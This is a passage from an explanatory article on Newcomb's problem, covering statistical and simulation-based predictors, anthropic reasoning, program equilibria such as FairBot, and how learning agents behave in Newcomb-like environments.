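Neal's objection that this leaves her no time to reflect matters because thinking before the predictor fills the box can causally affect what goes into it. Suppose the agent considers the problem for an hour and decides to take one box, and the machine detects her decision. Her decision has then helped cause the million to be there. Causal theorists can therefore recommend deciding on one box, for the same reason that they recommend taking the one-boxing pill before a scan. Spohn's claim that the decision comes before the prediction is correct here, though it is doubtful when the scan takes place on Monday.

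The causal theorist would still advise the agent to switch to taking both boxes in the last fraction of a second, if she can. The stopping experiment suggests that people can sometimes cancel a movement that late, but a good detector might foresee a planned switch. Viger and colleagues made this argument about late changes of mind.

The obvious fix is to give the agent more time to decide. Schmidt's 1998 version of the problem allows one minute, but Neal is scarcely more impressed by it, and notes that the paper arguing for it clearly took longer than a minute to write. A predictor of this kind would have to read a serious decision from the agent's brain hours before she makes it, which none of the experiments described here attempted.

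### Neal's statistical predictor

The predictor in Neal's realistic facility sorts people into categories rather than trying to detect their decisions. It might define 16 categories by four yes-or-no facts: whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is shorter than 180 cm, and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. These facts need not cause the choice. Height, for instance, may be useful only because it is a clue to a person's sex, which might be related to how people choose.

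Few of these facts are about the agent's present mental state, so this predictor reads the agent's state only in a weak sense. But the same method would work with categories of brain scan, and the predictor would then be a version of the matching predictor that caused problems for FDT.

To see how it works, suppose there are only two categories. In Neal's example, one contains 80% of the population, and 5% of its members take one box. The other contains 20%, and 55% of its members take one box. Out of 1,000 people, this gives:

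| | Larger category | Smaller category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Take both boxes | 760 | 90 | 850 |

The simplest rule is to forecast whatever most people in the category do. The predictor is then right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). Neal wants the same accuracy for both groups, so he lets the predictor randomise. Let w be a category's share of the population, q the proportion of its members who take one box, and p the probability with which the predictor forecasts one-boxing for them. Its accuracy is

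for one-boxers: Σ p × q × w ÷ Σ q × w

for two-boxers: Σ (1 − p) × (1 − q) × w ÷ Σ (1 − q) × w

with each sum running over the categories. In the example, the predictor does best by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It is then right about 77% of both groups. At that accuracy, EDT values one-boxing at $770,000 and two-boxing at $231,000. A second example with three categories reaches about 71%.

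Neal made up these proportions to illustrate the method, so they are not evidence of how well a real predictor would do, but he thinks it "pretty much certain" that a real predictor could do substantially better than 50.05%. That threshold is very low. If half the population one-boxed 50.05% of the time and the other half 49.95% of the time, a predictor who knew which half each person belonged to would be right exactly 50.05% of the time. Finding a difference that small would take data on millions of people, so in practice the predictor would look for larger differences.

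Collecting the data is difficult because people may not do in a real Newcomb problem what they say they would do in an imaginary one. The predictor therefore has to convince a large sample of people that they are facing a real one before it can predict their choices. Neal suggests bribing others to pose as satisfied former participants. The predictor also has to give the sample a figure for its accuracy, and their choices may depend on that figure. If the data don't support it, the predictor tries a lower figure on new people until the claimed accuracy matches the measured accuracy.

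The accuracy people are told and the accuracy the predictor achieves might never match. People told that the predictor is 70% accurate might behave in a way that makes it right only 65% of the time, people told 65% might reduce it to 60%, and so on down to chance. Neal sees little reason to expect this, since people do not obviously become harder to predict when they think the predictor is worse.

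With more traits, there are soon too many categories to study separately. Twenty yes-or-no traits produce more than a million. Neal's solution is a statistical model of only the pairwise relationships among the traits and the choice, which requires 231 numbers instead of about two million. The predictor can then group people by their estimated probability of one-boxing and check each group against a fresh sample in case the model is wrong.

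### What the participant knows about herself

The philosophy student in the Cassandra story knew her category and could work out the forecast for it, so her choice gave her no further evidence about the box. If a participant has no idea which category she is in, her credence that the forecast is correct should equal the predictor's overall accuracy, whichever act she chooses.

Most real participants would be somewhere in between. Neal considers someone who knows her category but has no idea how its members usually choose. When the predictor is 70% accurate and the two categories contain 80% and 20% of the population, she should be about 72% confident in the forecast if she is in the larger category and 63% if she is in the smaller. Strong opinions about how people in her category choose can shift these figures much further. In Neal's most extreme example, a member of the smaller category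 should be 76.9% confident in the forecast if she takes one box, but only 28.7% if she takes both.

That falls far short of Neal's own requirement, yet EDT and CDT still disagree. She thinks the million is there with probability 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.713 if she takes both. The gap of 0.056 is 56 times what EDT needs to recommend one-boxing, and her expected payoff under EDT is $769,000 from one-boxing and $714,000 from two-boxing. Neal's condition helps keep the problem tidy, but the two theories can disagree in realistic cases that fall well short of it.

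Private knowledge is harder to deal with. A participant may have grown up with unusual religious beliefs, or may think of an argument for two-boxing that seems to her clever and new. She could then reasonably doubt that statistics about other people apply to her. Neal regards this as the biggest threat to his proposal. The predictor can reduce it by keeping the categories secret, or by making them so narrow that the traits she considers unusual are common in hers. Neither measure would convince everyone, but the proposal can work as long as some participants see themselves as typical.

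Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published the closest thing to a test of the method in 1992. Forty people answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas and then faced a small Newcomb problem, with 20 points in one box and either 250 or nothing in the other. The experimenters told them that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. They also said that 92% of people who took one box had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who took both. There was no program, but 65% of the participants took one box.

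Shafir and Tversky then looked for a rule that would have worked. A simple one, based on the earlier answers, correctly classified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. With these prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy is above 54%, so a program using the rule would have been accurate enough. Neal warns that the figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the rule using the same forty people they tested it on. The stakes were also only about a dollar. Even so, the rule was tested on the choice between one box and two, which none of the brain experiments examined, and it required only a questionnaire.

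## Predicting an agent by running a copy of it

A predictor who relies on questionnaires or categories will misjudge some people. Neal argues that a predictor who was almost never wrong would have to simulate each participant's thoughts. He favours two-boxing against predictors who use categories, but thinks that CDT recommends one-boxing against a predictor who simulates. The argument has six steps:

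1. A predictor who is almost never wrong must be right even about people whose choices depend on small details of their thinking.
2. No two brains match in such detail, so statistics about other people cannot show what the details will lead to.
3. The predictor must therefore use its scan to simulate the person's thoughts.
4. A simulation this detailed is conscious, and nothing in its experience reveals that it is a simulation.
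5. An agent who faces such a predictor therefore does not know whether she is the person or the simulation.
6. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real opaque box or leave it empty, and she wants the real person to have the money.

Neal had the idea in the 1980s. According to *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the journal *Mind* rejected his paper on it. Aaronson arrived at the idea independently in 2005, with a shorter argument. He defined "you" as anything sufficient to predict your future behaviour. By that definition, an accurate predictor contains another copy of you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. The definition replaces the first four steps of Neal's argument, so anyone who doubts those steps has equal reason to doubt the definition.

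### The causal calculation

Suppose the agent knows that the predictor simulates her once. The table shows what the real person receives in each case.

| | She is real, box full | She is real, box empty | She is simulated, real person takes one | She is simulated, real person takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
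| Advantage of one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is better if she is real and one-boxing is better if she is simulated, so neither option is dominant. Let q be her credence that she is the simulation. Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is

q × $1,000,000 − (1 − q) × $1,000

which is positive whenever q is above 1/1001, or about 0.1%. Neal sets q at 1/2, which makes one-boxing worth $499,500 more, however accurate the simulation is.

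EDT also recommends one-boxing here, by a margin of $999,000 × R. For an accurate simulation this is about twice the CDT figure, because EDT also treats the agent's choice as evidence of what her other copy will do, while CDT counts only the effects of the copy who is choosing. If both copies one-box, each contributes $499,500, for a total of $999,000.

### Objections to the premises

Accurate prediction does not always require a simulation. A commenter on Aaronson's post suggested that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would need to find out only whether a person knew and accepted it. Someone predicted this way has no simulated copy, so by Aaronson's own reasoning she should take both boxes. Similarly, a predictor who faced only philosophers with long-settled views might predict 99.99% of them correctly by reading their publications. A nearly perfect record is therefore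 good evidence of simulation only if it includes people who were undecided or erratic.

CDT can favour one-boxing even if the agent is not sure that the predictor simulates her. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that it runs a conscious simulation of her, and that if it does, she is equally likely to be the original or the simulation. Her q is then 0.5%, five times the threshold, and CDT favours one-boxing by $4,005. CDT favours two-boxing only if she puts the chance of a conscious simulation below about 0.2%.

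This low threshold also weakens the objection that functionalism may be false. Neal considers the view that a detailed simulation would be a "zombie" that behaves like a person but has no experiences. An agent who is certain of this view knows that she is not the simulation, and Neal thinks she should treat the forecast like one based on categories and take both boxes. But an agent who knows that the predictor runs a simulation should still one-box even if she is 99% sure that it isn't conscious.

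The right value of q is also disputable. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin and fills the opaque box at random on heads. On tails, it simulates the agent and acts on the result. The agent must now divide her credence between a world with one copy of her and a world with two.

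The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure. A person wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and cannot remember any earlier awakening. "Halfers" think she should still consider heads and tails equally likely, which gives q = 1/4 in the Newcomb case. "Thirders" think she should give equal credence to being each copy she expects to exist, which gives q = 1/3. CDT favours one-boxing by $249,250 on the halfer view and by about $332,667 on the thirder view.

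The model extends to other levels of accuracy. A predictor who simulates the agent with probability 2R − 1 and otherwise guesses at random is right with probability R. A thirder who follows CDT should one-box against this predictor when R is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for EDT. For a halfer who follows CDT, the threshold is just under 0.501. If every predictor worked this way, CDT and EDT would hardly ever disagree about Newcomb's problem.

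Many predictors do not run a copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even then, because it matches what she does. This is hard to accept when the predictor tests a gene or looks up a category, because an agent who is weighing arguments about the boxes knows that she is not an entry in a table.

Neal sets aside another worry about q, that anyone able to simulate a participant this well could also simulate the whole scenario, with no real person and no real money. This would not change the comparison, because neither choice would then earn anything for anyone.

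The last step of Neal's argument requires the agent to care about the real person. If she is the simulation, she will probably cease to exist soon after choosing and will never spend the money. If she would care about nothing in that case, she should decide as though she were real, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre and perhaps incoherent. He argues that she changes from minute to minute, so caring only about the person she is now would also exclude her own future self. This goes too far, because people can coherently care more about their own future than about a duplicate's. But the argument requires only a little concern for the real person. When q is 1/2, she should one-box if a dollar for the real person is worth more than a tenth of a cent to her. Neal also suggests in his 2006 paper that she might have planned to give the money to charity,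 in which case it would not matter to her which copy she is.

One could also deny that this case is still Newcomb's problem. Neal's own conditions require participants to be confident that the predictor fills the boxes before they choose, and an agent who may be the simulation cannot be confident of that. If the case counts, EDT and CDT agree about it, so it cannot help decide between them. Neal concludes that the intuitive appeal of one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor is no longer a reason to prefer EDT. This is a good reply to people who one-box only because the predictor is so accurate, but it does not affect an evidentialist who would one-box against a scanner that is right 60% of the time.

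### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor with an imperfect scan might run several simulations, with some randomness in each, and go with the majority. Neal works out the case of three simulations. Suppose that every copy of the agent, real or simulated, uses its own randomiser and takes one box with probability p. At least two of the three simulations then take one box with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

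The real person does best on average when p is about 0.99983. Her expected payoff is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if she one-boxed every time. She gains because she gets an extra $1,000 whenever her own randomiser selects both boxes, while a single simulation that takes both boxes will almost never change the majority if the copies nearly always one-box.

The agent can find the same probability without knowing which copy she is. She is real with probability 1/4 and simulated with probability 3/4. If she is simulated, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is therefore

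(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000

At the best value of p this is zero, so she has no reason to regret either result of randomising. Two-boxing would look better if p were slightly higher, and one-boxing would look better if p were slightly lower. Neal takes the example to refute the idea that the copies are one person who must make one choice.

CDT also permits a much worse outcome in this case. Suppose the agent is sure that every copy will take both boxes. If she is a simulation, she cannot change the majority on her own, and if she is real, one-boxing would cost her $1,000. She and all her copies therefore take both boxes, and the real person leaves with $1,000.

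Cooper and colleagues prove that in a wide range of other problems too, CDT permits the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance, provided the agent has suitable beliefs about which copy she may be. But CDT can also permit other policies. In one of their examples, Dorothea faces a Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin who decides twice. She can model each of the twin's decisions as a noisy majority vote among three simulations of herself, so she is 6/7 confident that she is one of the six simulations. CDT permits her to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy. It also permits her never to cooperate, or to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy.

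The approach also fails completely in some problems. If a small change in the agent's probabilities can cause a sudden jump in how others respond, CDT may not permit the best policy under any reasonable beliefs about which copy she is. Believing she may be a simulation therefore brings CDT's advice closer to EDT's, but does not guarantee that she will choose the policy that earns the most.

### Programs as predicted agents

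A predictor can copy a program exactly. Neal adds that if the program also deliberates in an artificial environment with no outside input, running the copy there on a faster computer gives a perfect forecast. He does not assume that the right choice for such a program is also right for a human. For example, it is unclear whether a program and its duplicate running on two computers would be two conscious beings or one.

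Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox* describes a deterministic automaton whose program is to collect as many puppies as possible. Box B contains one puppy. Box A contains three if the predictor expects the automaton to open only A, and one if it expects the automaton to open both. When the forecast is correct, the automaton gets three puppies by opening only A and two by opening both. The predictor forecasts by running a perfect simulation of the automaton, and neither the automaton nor the simulation can tell which of the two it is. Since the simulation runs before the predictor fills the boxes, Constructor Theory concludes that the automaton should open only A.

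As a causal argument, this needs a value for q. Opening only A gains two puppies if the automaton is the simulation and loses one if it is the real automaton, so CDT recommends opening only A when q is above 1/3, a much higher threshold than 1/1001. Both automata run the same algorithm, but this does not by itself favour opening only A, since that algorithm could be one that always opens both boxes.

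For the automaton, choosing means comparing the options and carrying out the one that its program ranks higher. Its program and inputs allow only one result, but the comparison still produces the act, much as a person's deliberation does if determinism is true. None of this requires consciousness. The automaton is uncertain which copy it is if its inputs are the same in both runs, and its credence can be a number in memory. An argument about programs therefore need not assume functionalism. FDT also doesn't need q, because it treats both runs as depending on the output of one function. Cooper and colleagues point out that, on the simulation account, each copy influences either the forecast or the final act, but not both.

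Constructor Theory adds that a perfect forecast is compatible with creativity. Nobody can know a new idea before someone has it, but a simulation of the person is another thinker who can have the idea first, and the predictor can then learn it from the simulation.

The predictor must also give the simulation the inputs that the real program will receive. Suppose a program reads a clock and takes one box on Monday and both on Tuesday. If the predictor runs a copy on Monday without changing the clock, the copy takes one box. The real program then takes both on Tuesday and gets $1,001,000. If the predictor sets the copy's clock to Tuesday, it correctly forecasts that the program will take both, and the program gets $1,000. Under Pragmatic FDT, an agent who can tell the simulation from reality should take one box in the simulation and both in reality. A long record of correct forecasts about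 agents who follow this theory is therefore evidence that they could not tell the two apart.

If the agent can also simulate the predictor, the earlier regress returns: each simulation contains the other, and neither finishes unless something stops it.

### Programs that read each other's code

Computer scientists have studied this problem in open-source games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines these as games in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and returns an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own program. Each program can predict the other by reading its state. Most of the examples use the Prisoner's Dilemma.

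In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem for these games. Roughly, any outcome can be a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. For example, a program might cooperate only if the other program's text is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and if one player switches to a program that defects, the other player's program defects too. But even an extra space in one copy would end the cooperation.

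A more robust approach is to simulate the other program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program by Caspar Oesterheld that avoids endless simulation. With a small probability, say 1%, it cooperates without looking at its opponent, and otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the simulated move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 99 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and the others copy it. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates 1% of the time. The method works less well with three or more players, because each run must simulate several others and the number of runs could grow without limit.

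Other programs search for a proof about the opponent instead of running it. One is FairBot, studied by Barasz and colleagues in 2014, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let C be the statement that a FairBot cooperates with its copy. FairBot is designed so that if C is provable, then C is true, and the formal system can prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if C is provable, then C" can also prove C. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof and cooperates. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a proof-based FairBot and the program that simulates its opponent also cooperate with each other.

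Proof-based prediction is a further reason to doubt that accurate forecasts always require a simulation. A predictor can prove what a program will do without running it. The predictor then contains no running copy of the program, so the argument that the program may itself be the simulation does not apply.

FairBot defects only if no proof of its opponent's cooperation exists, so in practice a programmer has to limit how long it searches for one. *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, by transhumanist_atom_understander, reports an attempt from November 2026 to remove this limit. The new program looks for proofs of "I should cooperate" and "I should defect" at the same time, and acts on whichever it finds first. It cooperates with a copy of itself and never with a program that always defects. But it never finds a proof that it should defect, so against such a program it searches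 forever. The author calls the result a dead end. In Newcomb's problem, this kind of program might still be searching when the time to choose ran out.

Reading each other's code does not guarantee cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that every equilibrium of the original game in which players do not randomise is also an equilibrium of the open-source game, because players can submit programs that ignore their input. Two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium. Submitting a program differs from choosing in Newcomb's problem, because the other program reads the submitted program after the player has chosen it. Submitting FairBot can thus cause the other program to cooperate, so even CDT can recommend it. This resembles taking the one-boxing pill before the scan.

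### Agents that learn from experience

Programs can also learn what to do by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that estimate the average reward from each action, usually take the one with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others. The paper calls an environment Newcomb-like if rewards depend on both the action taken and the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each action. For example, if other drivers know that a self-driving car rarely takes risks, they may cut in front of it more often, so a policy of careful driving has a drawback that a single careful day would not.

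In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not which action the policy will produce on a given occasion. The opaque box holds 10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing, and the other box always holds 5. The predictor forecasts one-boxing with the same probability that the agent one-boxes.

| Agent's probability of one-boxing | Average reward from one box | Average reward from both |
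|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 |

For any fixed policy, two-boxing earns 5 more on average than one-boxing, so the agent learns to two-box more often. As it does, the predictor fills the opaque box less often, and both actions earn less on average. An agent that always one-boxed would average 10, but the learner can settle only on two-boxing, which averages 5.

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If such an agent settles on a policy, keeps trying every action often enough and forms accurate estimates, each action it takes must be the best one given that policy. This condition is close to Jeffrey's ratificationist test. If the agent stops exploring too early, it may keep one-boxing because it never learns what two-boxing would earn.

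The result also depends on what the predictor can foresee. If it forecasts each action with fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, one-boxing has the higher average reward. The same kind of agent then faces an ordinary learning problem and can learn to one-box.

Some agents never settle on a policy. In a symmetrical version of Death in Damascus, the only policy that passes the test is to choose each city half the time. An agent that nearly always goes to the city with the higher estimate cannot follow that policy. Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the agent's own probabilities, with losses ten times as large as wins. The agents kept switching between moves in cycles that grew longer.

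Bell and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that evaluates policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents who cannot assign probabilities to everything they are uncertain about. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across a set of possible worlds.

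In the Newcomb test, the opaque box held $10 or nothing and the transparent box held $1. The agent compared policies that one-box with different probabilities, accounting for how each policy would affect the forecast. It one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below. This is the best policy for these payoffs, and EDT has the same threshold.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the forecast depends on its policy, so it only had to calculate the best policy, not learn it from experience. It succeeded because it treated the forecast as depending on the policy, and worst-case reasoning played no part. The agent's approach and EDT both recommend one-boxing in this test, so the test cannot show whether, as Aryal and colleagues suggest, the agent one-boxes for the right reason while EDT does so without modelling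 the causal structure correctly.

In another experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent does learn, but there is no predictor. The agent repeatedly chooses between two options. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better option also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worse of the safe and risky worlds, while an ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky. Regret is the difference between an agent's expected reward and that of the best policy for an agent that knew which world it was in.

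| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent that wrongly expected a safe world, but no better than one with accurate expectations. When nearly all worlds were safe, its caution made its median regret about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's.
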